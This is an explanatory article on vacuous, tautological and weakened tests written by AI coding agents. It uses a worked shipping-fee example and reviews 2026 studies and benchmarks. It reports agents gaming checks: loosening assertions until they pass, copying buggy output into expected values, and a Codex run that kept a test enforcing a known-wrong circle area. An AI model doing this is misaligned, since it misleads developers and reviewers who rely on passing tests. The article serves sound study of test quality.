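# Tautological and vacuous tests written by AI coding agents

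## How a passing test can check nothing

Vacuous and tautological tests are automated software tests that pass whether or not the program does what it should. A vacuous test checks nothing about the program's behaviour. A tautological test compares the program's result with an expected answer taken from the program itself, so the two match even if the program is wrong. Programmers wrote both kinds long before AI, but they matter more now because AI coding agents write both a program and its tests, and people often accept the program because the tests pass.

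A coding agent is a large language model that works in a loop with access to tools. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loop works. The model chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the outcome to the model, and this repeats until the task counts as complete. Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Devin are examples of coding agents. Their work usually reaches a project as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that developers review before merging. A survey cited in the paper found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 active GitHub repositories as of February 2026.

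An automated test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program under known conditions. Its main line is usually an assertion, which compares what the code did with what it should have done and fails the test if they differ. Testers use the term "oracle" for whatever determines what the code should have done, which in most tests is the assertions and their expected values. Developers collect tests into a suite and rerun it after each change. The suite passes if no assertion fails and nothing crashes.

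When the oracle is sound, a passing suite is decent evidence that the code works, because each assertion could have failed. If a later change breaks something, a test that used to pass will fail. Work with coding agents relies heavily on this evidence. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) considers the ability to execute its own code the defining characteristic of a coding agent, since it lets the agent keep revising until the code works, and he calls automated tests "no longer optional". But Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* that the agents themselves often wrote the tests people rely on. An agent that misreads the task can put the same misreading into both the code and the test.

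### One wrong function, five tests

Take a shop whose rule is that orders of 50 and up ship free and smaller orders pay 5. An agent writes this Python function:

```python
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5
```

The comparison should be `>=`. An order of exactly 50 pays 5 when it should pay nothing; for every other amount the function is right. Here are five tests, all at the one input where it is wrong:

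```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

def test_a():
    shipping(50)

def test_b():
    shipping = Mock(return_value=0)
    assert shipping(50) == 0

def test_c():
    assert shipping(50) == 5

def test_d():
    assert shipping(50) >= 0

def test_e():
    assert shipping(50) == 0
```

Test (a) calls the function and throws the answer away. Only a crash could make it fail.

Test (b) uses a mock, a stand-in that replaces part of the program during a test and returns preset answers. Mocks are useful for things like testing a checkout page without charging a real card. But here the mock replaces the function under test, so the assertion compares 0 with the 0 that the test's author typed one line earlier. Real cases are harder to spot, partly because the mock may sit at the top of the file, far from the assertion. *The Problem With Your AI Tests*, by the developer Michael Bromley, shows a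 case in which the real function runs but only passes along a customer record from a mock, so the test compares the mock's data with itself.

The author of test (c) ran the function, saw that it returned 5, and wrote 5 as the expected value, which makes the test tautological. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls this a fault-enforcing test. It passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody fixes the fault, so the fix looks like the mistake. The paper connects such tests to the oracle problem, the long-standing difficulty of writing assertions that express what the code is meant to do. When the code is the main description of its own intended behavior, a language model may infer the expected values from what the code does now.

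Suppose test (d) began as `== 0`, failed, and passed after its author changed the comparison to `>= 0`. It is now a weakened test, because any charge that is not negative satisfies it, including a charge of 900. Bromley describes a similar test of a 10% discount. It asserts that the order total is at least 0, that some discount was applied and that a list of adjustments exists, but never what the total should be. He also describes tests that check the amount if the refund succeeded and otherwise check that an error code exists. These tests will pass even if a refund that should have gone through didn't.

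The 0 in test (e) comes from the shop's rule, and the test correctly fails. It is the only one of the five that reveals the bug, but also the only one that looks like a problem in the test results.

### Scoring the tests

Nobody can read every test this closely, so researchers and developers use three measures. Line coverage is the share of code lines that run during the tests. For a mutation score, a tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change. A test kills a mutant by failing on it, and the score is the share of mutants killed. The shipping function has three obvious mutants, made by changing `>` to `>=`, 0 to 1, or 5 to 6. The emptied-function check removes the function's whole body and makes it return `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and a test that still passes is vacuous.

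| Test | Result on the present code | Line coverage | Mutants killed | With the function emptied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) asserts nothing | passes | full | 0 of 3 | passes |
| (b) checks a mock | passes | none | 0 of 3 | passes |
| (c) asserts 5, from the output | passes | full | 2 of 3 | fails |
| (d) asserts at least 0 | passes | full | 0 of 3 | crashes |
| (e) asserts 0, from the rule | fails | full | 2 of 3, on the corrected code | fails |

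Coverage flags only the test that uses a mock. Test (a) gets full coverage because it runs the line, and coverage doesn't measure whether a test checks the result. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests with only ordinary inputs can reach the same line coverage as tests that also try the boundaries. A shipping test at 80 would score as well as one at 50 but miss the bug. The software writer Martin Fowler concluded in *Test Coverage* (2012) that coverage is good for finding untested code but of little use for grading existing tests. Pasternak and colleagues count coverage only from passing tests. This is a reasonable precaution, but test (e) would get no credit on the faulty function because it fails there.

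The mutation score does measure checking, and it is correctly zero for tests (a), (b) and (d), but it is wrong for test (c). Changing 5 to 6 makes the function return 6, so the test fails and kills that mutant. With 0 changed to 1, the function still returns 5 for an order of 50, so that mutant survives. Changing `>` to `>=` makes the function return 0, so the test fails and the tool records another kill. But that last mutant is the correct program, so half of test (c)'s score comes from rejecting correct code.

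Test (e) can only be scored on corrected code, because it already fails on the current code and failing on a mutant would show nothing. In the corrected function, the first mutation is reversed and changes `>=` to `>`. Test (e) kills that mutant and the one that changes 0 to 1, but misses the one that changes 5 to 6. The correct test and the copied one therefore both score two out of three, each measured against the code it passes on. A mutation score treats the present code as correct, and Charoosaei and colleagues make the same criticism of evaluations that check whether a test passes and covers the changed lines, since a test with the wrong expectation can do both.

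Mutation testing can still be useful on faulty code. In *Critiquing tests* (2026) on the ploeh blog, the programmer Mark Seemann uses the same mutation, greater-than to greater-than-or-equal, to illustrate that a suite has missed an edge case if no test fails after the change. A developer whose shipping tests use only 20 and 80 would see the mutant survive, think about an order of exactly 50, look up the rule and find the bug. But a developer who only wants a better score can kill the same mutant by writing test (c).

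Crashes can also inflate the mutation score. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, found a method in the Java library jsoup whose 69 mutants were all killed by crashes, although no test failed when the method's whole body was removed. Shi and colleagues therefore exclude kills that come from unexpected crashes when they measure the strength of assertions. Even when no kills come from crashes, the score is hard to interpret. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, points out that nobody has validated an absolute scale for it. A score of 50% therefore has no fixed meaning, although higher-scoring suites tend to find more faults than lower-scoring suites of the same size.

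Emptying the function exposes tests (a) and (b), because they still pass. Test (c) fails, as it should, since it does check something. The weakened test (d) fails only because it crashes when Python cannot compare `None` with 0. Pasternak and colleagues count a crash as a failure. By their definition, 8% to 14% of the tests from three agents were vacuous, compared with 11% of human-written tests. The result depends on what the emptied function returns. The tool that Vera-Pérez and colleagues built for Java tries both 0 and 1 for a function that returns a whole number. Test (d) would pass with both, which exposes it. Trying only 0 would be a mistake, because the good test (e) also passes with 0.

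### Seeing a test fail

The revert check uses the project's own history instead of artificial changes. Leith's version takes a test that arrived with a bug fix, confirms that it passes, restores the production code from before the fix, and runs the test again. The test should now fail. Suppose a developer corrects the shipping function and adds one of the five tests in the same pull request. Test (e) fails when the old `>` is restored. Tests (a), (b) and (d) pass on both versions, so the check catches them, including the weakened test that emptying the function did not catch. Test (c) fails on the corrected code, so the check stops before restoring the old code.

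Most of the tests that survived Leith's check had assertions that passed under both the old behaviour and the new. Sometimes the cause was the test's input. In one case, the fix had replaced a loose rule for recognising a data structure with a stricter one, but the test's only sample satisfied both rules.

The check shows that a test distinguishes the old code from the new, but not that the new code is right. If the shop had charged a flat 7 before the agent wrote its faulty function, test (c) would fail on the old code, pass on the new, and count as effective. The check also makes sense only where the change was supposed to alter the behaviour under test. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, found that in 17 of 28 merged fixes the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. A speed-up should not change results, so some of those tests may be good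 tests of the output, but they are not evidence that the code got faster.

Seemann makes a more general argument for seeing a test fail in the ploeh blog's *How do you know that your code works?* (2025). A programmer who writes the test before the code can predict that it will fail. If it passes, the test is broken, perhaps because its assertion is always true. If it fails, the programmer can write the code and predict that the test will now pass. Someone who writes the test afterwards can check only the second prediction and has lost "half of the scientific evidence". A pass alone is equally consistent with a working test, an assertion that cannot fail, a bug copied into the expected value, or a test that never reaches the code in question. Seemann thinks reading the test carefully is no substitute for seeing it fail, because programmers wrongly judge code to be correct all the time.

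*Empirical characterization testing* (ploeh blog, 2025) recommends checking tests of existing code by breaking the code on purpose. For each assertion, the programmer writes the test, sees it pass, breaks the code so that the assertion should fail, sees it fail, and then restores the code. A January 2026 post on the same blog applies this argument to language models. A model that generates tests for existing code skips the failing run, which leaves "tests as ceremony". According to the post, telling the model to write its tests first helps only if a person follows the steps, and little changes if results switch between fail and pass too fast for anyone to inspect them.

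However, sabotage would not have caught test (c). Changing the 5 in the function to a 6 makes the test fail, so the assertion does check the output, but its expected value is wrong. Writing the test first works better here because there is no output yet to copy, so the author has to get the expected value from the rule.

Copying the code's output into a test is sometimes legitimate. Seemann quotes a recipe from Michael Feathers, an authority on old code that has no tests. The programmer writes an assertion that is bound to fail, uses the failure to learn what the code does, and changes the test to expect that. Such a characterization test records the code's present behaviour so that a later change to it will be noticed, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is correct. Test (c) is harmful when a reader mistakes it for a statement of the shop's rule.

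### Before AI

Human programmers also write passing tests that check nothing. In *Assertion Free Testing*, Fowler (2004) repeats a second-hand story about a consultancy that proudly showed its client a full set of passing tests, none of which contained an assertion. He adds that such a suite can reach 100% coverage and will still catch some crashes. The Test Smell Catalog lists this as a standard fault under the name *Line Hitter*. *RTj* (2019) presents a tool that looks for "rotten green tests", which contain assertions but pass without running them. The tool found 427 in open-source Java projects, including one in Apache Flink whose assertions would run only if an always-false condition were true.

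The emptied-function check is also older than coding agents. Niedermayr and colleagues (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, removed all the logic from one method at a time and checked whether any test failed. Vera-Pérez and colleagues did the same on 21 Java projects and found that 2,540 of 28,808 methods (9%) could lose their entire body without any test failing, even though tests ran all of them. The share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects. These are shares of methods, so they can't be compared directly with a rate of vacuous tests. In Apache Commons Codec, the researchers found a test that passed pairs of surnames to a method but asserted nothing about the results. When they added the missing assertion, they discovered that the first pair of names was wrong. The project accepted the correction, but when developers from three projects reviewed 101 of these methods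 with the researchers, they judged only 30 worth the extra testing.

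## The case that agents' tests give false confidence

Many developers who use coding agents report that the agents' tests pass, raise coverage and look thorough, but would miss serious bugs. If so, an agent's suite can be worse than no suite, because people rely on it when they decide to merge code.

### What developers report

In *The Rise of "Test Theater"* (2025), the developer Ben Houston named the problem after security measures that look protective but protect nobody. In the pattern he described, a programmer writes a function and then asks an AI assistant to test it, and the assistant produces a tautological test, like the shipping test that expected 5. He compared this to a student writing the exam after seeing the answers. Houston estimated that more than half of the tests he had seen merely mirrored the implementation. He added that such tests make code harder to change, since hundreds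 of them may depend on how it currently works.

Bromley, whose e-commerce framework Vendure has about 2,000 hand-written end-to-end tests, describes other faults besides the mocked customer record and the loose discount test. He has seen test files that never import the function under test, but contain a new copy of it and test that instead. He also finds that AI tends to test only the "happy path", the ordinary case in which nothing goes wrong. Its test of an averaging function might check that 1, 2 and 3 average to 2 but never try an empty list, though the same tools are good at generating such variants when asked.

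The programmer Gary Bernhardt, whom the engineer and blogger Dan Luu quotes, says that opponents of mocking once invented absurd examples of its overuse, and that agents now make "those pathologies the backbone of your testing strategy". *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) offers some support for this. It covers 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, against 26% of the rest. These figures don't distinguish needless mocks from useful ones, although the paper does quote Kent Beck, the programmer best known for promoting test-driven development, on a model that used a mock "even though the actual object is fine".

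Luu had already reported in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026) that everyone he had talked to who cares about testing considers the tests that models write by default "somewhere between worthless and marginally useful". The compiler engineer Em Chu told him that models seem to aim for tests "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". The people he met who raved about these tests turned out to have done almost no testing before.

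That last observation is a reason to be cautious about all of these reports, since people's ratings depend on what they are used to. Several people describe overlapping faults, and Bromley shows the code, so the patterns are real. But the reports can't show how common the faults are, because a developer will remember an absurd test and forget the many ordinary ones. Houston's "more than 50%" is an impression from early 2025, not a count. Bromley reports that an AI reviewer told to hunt for weak tests found problems in 30% of one project's pull requests, but that is a share of pull requests, not of tests, and he doesn't say how many of the reviewer's complaints were right.

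### Counting assertions

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) tried to quantify the problem using 33,596 pull requests that five agents (Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) had opened in 2,807 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. The study combined all of the agent's changes to each test file in a pull request into one patch, which gave 86,156 patches. A program searched the added lines for the assertion patterns of common testing frameworks and sorted the patches into eight categories.

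| What the added lines contain | Rating |
|---|---|
| No assertion pattern | weak |
| Only checks that something exists | weak |
| Only true-or-false checks, with no value compared | weak |
| Only checks that the code called a mock | weak |
| Only a match against a stored snapshot of output | weak |
| Equality or comparison with a value | strong |
| Checks of an error, a type or the contents of a collection | strong |
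| Two or more kinds of strong check | strong |

The five weak categories took in 80.2% of the patches. Another 11.3% compared a value, and 5.7% combined several kinds of strong check.

The program analysed only the added lines, so this result doesn't mean that four in five tests check next to nothing. If an agent renames a variable in a file that already holds thirty good assertions, the patch may contain no assertion and count as weak. Banik and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on newly created files, where the patch is the whole file. Among those files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. That is still a poor result, because a third of Claude Code's new test files and about four-fifths of Codex's had no strong check. Codex also opened 65% of the pull requests, so its results weigh heavily in the pooled 80.2%.

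The ratings are rough even for new files. A true-or-false assertion is a good test of a function that answers yes or no, but it counts as weak. So would a file of shared helper functions in a test folder, which needs no assertions. The search can detect an equality check but not whether the expected value is right. Of the five shipping tests, it would rate only test (a) as weak. The test of a mock, the copied 5 and the "at least 0" each compare a value, so it would rate all three as strong. Two of the researchers labelled 384 patches by hand, and the program's labels matched theirs on 86.7%. The program usually finds the right category, but the categories don't show whether a test could catch a bug.

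Banik and colleagues' results give little support to Bernhardt's complaint. When they counted the mock-only and snapshot-only patches as strong, the share of weak patches changed by less than one percentage point. However, their search would miss a case like Bromley's customer record, where the assertion compares values that the mock supplies.

The study also recorded whether the pull requests were merged, which gives some evidence about confidence. Projects merged 72.6% of those whose test files had only weak checks, and 59.7% of those with several kinds of strong check. Pull requests in the second group were larger, drew more review and were in more popular repositories. After adjustment for agent, size, repository popularity, type of task and language, several kinds of strong check were associated with 28% higher odds of merging. Reviewers may therefore give some credit for strong checks,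 but projects still merged most of the pull requests that had only weak ones. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents that wrote them are more than a year older than the current ones.

### Running the tests on broken programs

An assertion can compare exact values and still pass when the code does nothing. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, gives agents 90 test-writing tasks in real projects. Its grading includes a version of the emptied-function check that replaces the relevant code with a do-nothing stub.

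One task concerned the function that handles incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document management program. The stub reduced the whole function to `return 0`. GPT-5.4 tested the function on messages already marked as seen, which left it nothing to do. The test asserted that the function returned 0, that a call count was 0 and that two messages remained in the mailbox, all of which were also true with the stub. The reference solution used cases in which the function has to act. In one, the function deletes messages and the mailbox shrinks from three to one, which doesn't happen with the stub.

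GPT-5.4's test would catch a later change that made the program process old mail again, but it provides no evidence that mail handling works. A search for assertion patterns would still rate it as strong. Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found the same problem when they examined why the top models' tests failed this check. The models had written plenty of tests, but the assertions were too weak to fail when the code was removed.

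The best score in May 2026 was GPT-5.4's 44.36%. By November, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* page listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 67.04% and Claude Opus 5 at 62.22%. These scores measure more than the stub check, because an agent must also cover every case that human experts marked as essential. In its analysis of the earlier models, Scale Labs found that missing cases were the biggest cause of failure. Models that wrote more tests also failed the stub check more often, partly because every listed test must fail on the stub, so a single unrelated test can make the whole attempt fail.

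Missing cases are also the main finding of *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026), a much larger benchmark. *TestSuiteBench* asked agents to write complete test suites for 165 open-source command-line programs, given only a detailed written specification, typically over 5,000 words long, and no code. The agents had no implementation to mirror, which rules out the circularity Houston described.

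To grade the suites, the researchers needed programs that were wrong in known ways. Ordinary mutation tools make their changes without regard to what the program is for. Egashira and colleagues started from the requirements instead:

1. For each section of the specification, they picked up to six tests from a reference suite.
2. For each of those tests, a coding agent altered the working program so that it broke the requirement behind the test.
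3. They kept the best three mutants per section and had an agent narrow them, so that as few other tests as possible would fail.
4. They dropped any mutant that the intended test didn't kill, or that more than 20% of the other tests killed.

This left an average of 74 mutants per program, 73% of which fail exactly one reference test. Mutants this narrow could easily become unfair. In an early version for hostctl, a tool that adds domain names to a computer's host list, the mutant failed only for the three domain names in the reference test, which nobody else would think to try. The researchers therefore told the agents to break the program's logic. The revised mutant keeps only the first of three domains, whatever their names.

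Only tests that pass on the correct program count towards the mutation score. In separate runs, each model also wrote the program itself from the same specification.

| Model | Mutation score of its tests | Share of its tests that are valid | Share of reference tests its program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
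| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

Almost all of the assertions in Opus 5's tests held for the correct program, yet its test suites missed nearly half of the broken programs. Uncertainty about the right answers doesn't explain the misses. When the researchers gave Sol the working program to experiment with, its share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but its mutation score only rose from 37.7% to 38.1%. Raising Sol's effort setting to "xhigh" helped more, bringing its mutation score to 46.5%.

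The shortfall is partly due to the number of tests, as Sol wrote only about a fifth as many as the reference suites contain. But Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer than the reference suites and still missed a great deal, often because it never tried the right combination of inputs. The specification for ast-grep, a code search tool, allows searching several files at once, but one mutant ignores every file after the first. Opus 5 caught it by searching two files, while Sol missed it because it only ever searched one. Another mutant outputs a command-completion script for the Zsh shell when the user requests one for Elvish, a different shell. Opus 5 requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the wrong script passed.

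The ast-grep case suggests why a model can implement a specification better than it tests one. A program that loops over its file arguments handles a second file without anyone having to think about it, but a test covers that case only if it is deliberately written to supply two files.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that "agents can build software they cannot verify". The gap between the columns is wide, but the percentages aren't quite comparable. A program gets credit for all the ordinary behaviour it gets right, while each mutant breaks something that usually only one reference test catches. A coding agent also wrote the reference suites, with access to the running program, and they score 100% only because the researchers built the mutants around them. Nobody measured a human-written suite, so it's unknown whether a person would score above or below 55.5%. The researchers' specification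 also made testing easier. When they replaced it with the developers' own documentation for 30 of the programs, Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

### Telling agents how to test

Asking agents to use a better testing method might remedy weak default tests. Luu tried this in an experiment he published in September 2026. He had GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, implement the Zstd compression format in Rust, and graded each program with tests the agents never saw. He compared 30 conditions. Most named a testing technique or tool, some supplied a longer file of instructions, and one gave no testing advice. He ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort levels and scored it by the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

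No condition stood far above the rest, and the one with no advice scored well above average. Luu warns against reading much into the exact order. The instruction "make no mistakes", which he included as a joke, scored slightly above no advice, a result he attributes to chance. The write-up was also quick and mostly covered one task and one model. His account of what the agents did is more informative than the ranking.

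Agents told to use a particular testing technique mostly wrote their usual tests under its name. QuickCheck is a library for checking general rules against many random inputs, but in 63 of the 160 runs that used it, the agent checked only one rule. Agents told to try fuzzing, which means feeding a program randomised data, mainly sent random bytes that the program rejected at once. They generated random inputs with a realistic structure in only 10 of 160 runs, and half of those runs found real bugs. Agents told to compare independent implementations tended to write the same implementation twice, with the same bug in both. Some agents using Verus, a tool for proving code correct, wrote tautological proofs, whose conclusions repeated their assumptions.

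A test with correct assertions and expected values can still miss a bug solely because of its input. Zstd reads some of its data in the opposite order from the one in which it was written, and agents often forgot the reversal. Their tests missed the mistake because the test data was a palindrome. A program that gets the order backwards still gives the right answer for 1, 2, 1, but would fail on 1, 2, 3. Similarly, where Zstd splits data into four streams, many tests made all four identical, so a program could mix them up and still produce the correct output.

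This also helps explain why test-driven development, in which the programmer writes each test before the code it checks, didn't help the agents. Luu had predicted, with only 55% confidence, that it would do worse than average, and it did. The agents given this instruction wrote about twice as many tests as those given no advice. In 67 of 160 runs they had a failing test before they wrote any substantial code, compared with none by default. But their tests of the four-stream case were more likely to use identical, trivial streams. Seeing a test fail first doesn't help here, because a test on 1, 2, 1 fails while there is no code and then passes once the code exists, even with the reversal bug. Asking for Rust's built-in test framework also doubled the number of tests at the lower effort level but didn't improve correctness.

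Luu isn't sure why the agents chose easier inputs in the test-first runs. The programmer Yossi Kreinin suggested to him that someone who writes tests before the code doesn't yet know which cases will be hard. Luu also concedes that an advocate of the method would probably say these agents didn't practise it, since few of them worked in its characteristic small steps.

A few lines of advice that Luu wrote himself in a couple of minutes scored highest. Before coding, the agent had to think about where subtle bugs were likely, list plausible mistakes, and find a check that would give different results for the right and wrong versions. Luu recommended asymmetrical inputs and values on both sides of a boundary. He also asked agents to use random inputs that would get past the error handling, and to work out risky results again in a fresh context without seeing the code.

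With the advice, more of the agents produced random tests that exercised something meaningful, but they almost never did the fresh derivation properly and were no better at catching the reversal bug. In one run, the agent identified the reversed order as a risk, derived the answer independently and audited its code, but then tested the code with a palindrome, which is the same in either order and so could not reveal the bug.

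## The case that agents test as well as people do, and why the counts disagree

If an agent's tests miss half of a set of deliberately broken programs, people's tests might miss as many, so a team deciding who should write its tests needs to compare the two. Three studies from the second half of 2026 do this directly, and recent agents do fairly well in all of them.

### Claude against Django and Pandas

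In August 2026, Leith compared tests by Claude with tests from two large Python projects, the web framework Django and the data analysis library Pandas. In both projects, a maintainer reviews each contributor's tests before merging them. The main AI-written project was Extractor, a tool that recovers data formats from compiled Apple programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built it from scratch over several weeks, along with 1,423 tests. Nobody had asked for tests in 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or edited them. Leith never published the code, so Claude can't have seen these tests in training.

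| Measure, for single tests | Extractor (Claude) | Django | Pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail when the accompanying code change is reverted | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Mutants killed in the lines that changed with the test | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Mutants killed in all the code the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical flaw | 6 of 298 | 5 of 342 | 1 of 344 |
| Tests with a moderate flaw | 19.4% | 12.9% | 14.8% |

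Claude's tests are about as good as the human ones, judged by the revert check and the mutation scores. Whole suites also score about the same, with Extractor's suite killing 58.8% of mutants and the suite for a similar-sized part of Django killing 58.3%.

The revert check was lenient, though, because it counted a test as effective if it failed on the old code for any reason, including that the function it calls didn't exist yet. A test that calls a new function and asserts nothing would therefore count as effective. Five Extractor tests with real defects passed the check, three of them in this way. This probably inflates the results more for a project written from scratch than for Django or Pandas, where more of the changes repair existing code.

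The flaw counts come from AI agents that rated each test's design, and a person confirmed every critical flaw. One Extractor function looks up a program file by its exact path and, if that fails, by looser methods. Its test was meant to show that an exact match takes priority, but the test data held only one file, which the looser search also finds. When Leith disabled the exact-match step, the test still passed. Similarly, a Django test combined checks for an error and a warning so that the warning check never runs, and the test would still pass if somebody deleted the warning.

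In the paper's title, "not weaker" means not weaker by more than a certain margin. For critical flaws, the results rule out a rate for Extractor more than 2.3 percentage points above Django's or 3.2 above Pandas's. Those projects' rates are 1.5% and 0.3%, so Extractor's true rate could still be several times higher. Extractor did worse than both projects on moderate flaws, for which the paper doesn't report a margin.

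Extractor is also a single project, directed by one researcher and written in a language that Leith thinks Claude handles especially well. It may be unusually well tested for AI-written software. When Leith searched GitHub for similar projects, most of those advertised as AI-written had a few hundred lines and no real test suite. Leith did find two large open-source projects with many tests by Claude Opus 4.6 or later models: Quay, which stores packaged software, and AWX, which automates IT work. Critical flaws affected 8 of Quay's 214 AI-written tests and 3 of AWX's 102. Across all three projects, 17 of 614 AI-written tests (2.8%) had critical flaws, compared with 6 of 686 human-written ones (0.9%).

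So Claude's tests seem to have serious flaws somewhat more often, but such flaws are rare in both groups. Django and Pandas also set a high standard for comparison. Extractor had no independent reviewer and no large user base reporting bugs, and most human-written suites have probably had less scrutiny than Django's.

### Pull requests in 391 Java projects

Milanese and colleagues compared the two groups in much more ordinary projects. Their October 2026 study covers 114,134 pull requests merged in 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 18,375 showed traces of a coding agent, nearly always Codex, Copilot or Claude Code. The median repository had three stars on GitHub and three contributors.

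When all pull requests are pooled, agents and people changed tests about equally often (60.1% and 59.4%). But agents did more of their work in projects with less testing. Within a typical repository, and for changes of the same size, 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests changed tests, compared with 45.8% of the others.

Agents' new tests were also more likely to contain an oracle, meaning an assertion, a check on a mock or an expected error. Only 6.4% had none, compared with 10.6% of people's new tests. Part of that gap may exist because people more often put their checks in a shared helper method, where the researchers didn't count them. The measure is also lenient, since four of the five shipping tests would count as having an oracle, including the one that only checks a mock. In most other respects the new tests looked alike. Among tests with assertions, agents' averaged 2.39 and people's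 averaged 2.36, and the researchers found no difference in how well the suites covered the changed production code.

The clearest difference was in the upkeep of old tests. For every 100 pull requests of the same kind and size, about 7 to 10 more added a test with agent support than without, but 5 to 8 fewer modified one and 1 to 4 fewer deleted one. A project that relies on agents could therefore accumulate outdated tests, although the study didn't follow projects long enough to show this.

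The researchers conclude that their data don't settle whether agents weaken the tests they modify. Of the tests modified by agents, 0.79% lost their oracle altogether, compared with 0.49% of those modified by people. But these losses came from a few projects, and the researchers' statistical model gives the opposite result for a typical repository. Counting lost oracles would also miss most weakened tests, because they usually still contain an assertion, as when `== 0` is changed to `>= 0`.

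All of these pull requests had been merged, so the results leave out whatever reviewers rejected and include repairs that people made during review as if they were the agents' work. That could hide many bad tests. But the median agent-supported pull request was merged within 0.6 hours, which left little time for repairs. The median for the rest was 9.7 hours.

### Replacing the tests of 240 projects

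In November 2026, Pasternak and colleagues reported a controlled comparison that avoids the problem of review. They removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three agents write new suites: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Cursor with Grok 4.6, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. To make the projects harder to recognise, they renamed things in the code and stripped out documentation. This didn't always work. In some runs, Codex identified the library and planned to use what it knew of the original tests.

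| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutation score** | | | | |
| All 240 projects | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| 90 small (up to 1,000 lines) | 86.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 67.4% |
| 60 large (5,000 to 10,000 lines) | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| **Vacuous tests** | | | | |
| All 240 projects | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |
| 80 in Python | 10.1% | 7.4% | 3.9% | 7.9% |
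| 80 in C++ | 14.5% | 14.8% | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| 80 in Rust | 15.2% | 14.5% | 11.4% | 13.2% |
| 60 large | 13.8% | 13.7% | 7.9% | 13.6% |

All three agents score higher than the human suites overall, but their lead shrinks as projects grow, and Codex falls slightly behind on the large ones. Even these large projects have at most 10,000 lines, far fewer than Django. The agents' rates of vacuous tests hardly change with project size, so their lower scores on large projects probably come from behaviour they didn't test rather than a growing share of vacuous tests.

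On average, the three agents' rate of vacuous tests was half a percentage point below the human rate, well within the margin of error. But the agents had that rate despite instructions not to write tests that assert nothing or that only check that a call doesn't crash.

Pasternak and colleagues attribute much of the agents' lead to the number of tests. This fits Claude Code, which typically wrote over seven times as many tests as people did, each covering 2.2 lines of code, compared with 8.5 for a human test. It doesn't fit Codex, which had a higher mutation score than people but averaged fewer tests per project (47, compared with 263) and fewer assertions (154, compared with 217).

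Mutation scores don't show whether the expected values are right. The researchers also examined the recorded reasoning and actions from 675 Codex runs on 225 of the projects, and in 75 runs (11.1%) they found evidence that Codex had kept a faulty oracle. In one, Codex recognized that a geometry library calculated a circle's area as 2πr² instead of πr², but its final test still requires an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, twice the correct value. In another, Codex wrote a test that expected a specific error when inputs were missing. The program instead crashed later, while trying to subtract one missing value from another, and Codex changed the test to expect that crash.

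The instructions prohibited changes to the program and required the whole suite to pass, so Codex couldn't keep a correct test that failed, though it could have left the case out. The 11.1% is a share of runs, each of which produced dozens of tests, so the share of faulty tests may be far smaller. It also includes only faults that left evidence in the record, and no such record exists of how people wrote the original tests.

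A more careful prompt helped a little. Codex was told to derive expected results from a stated requirement or an independent calculation, and to measure coverage. On 41 projects, the mutation score rose from 70.0% to 73.6%, but the vacuous rate fell only from 3.9% to 3.6%.

### Weak assertions and mocks

Two studies of earlier agents' work also found modest differences from people. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used a program to classify the assertions in Python test files from pull requests. Weak assertions, such as those that only check that something exists, made up 14.6% of assertions in a random sample of agents' files and 11.9% in people's files. However, the program couldn't parse plain `assert` statements, which the popular pytest framework uses and which appear in all the shipping tests that assert anything. The researchers say this invalidates a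 direct comparison.

They also found that agents used values such as zero, null and an empty list more often than people did, which would count against Bromley's complaint that AI tests only the happy path. Zero appeared in 27.7% of cases for agents and 11.2% for people. But their program looked at the values passed to every function call in a test, including calls that make assertions, so it could have counted a check that a result equals 0 as a test of what happens when the input is 0.

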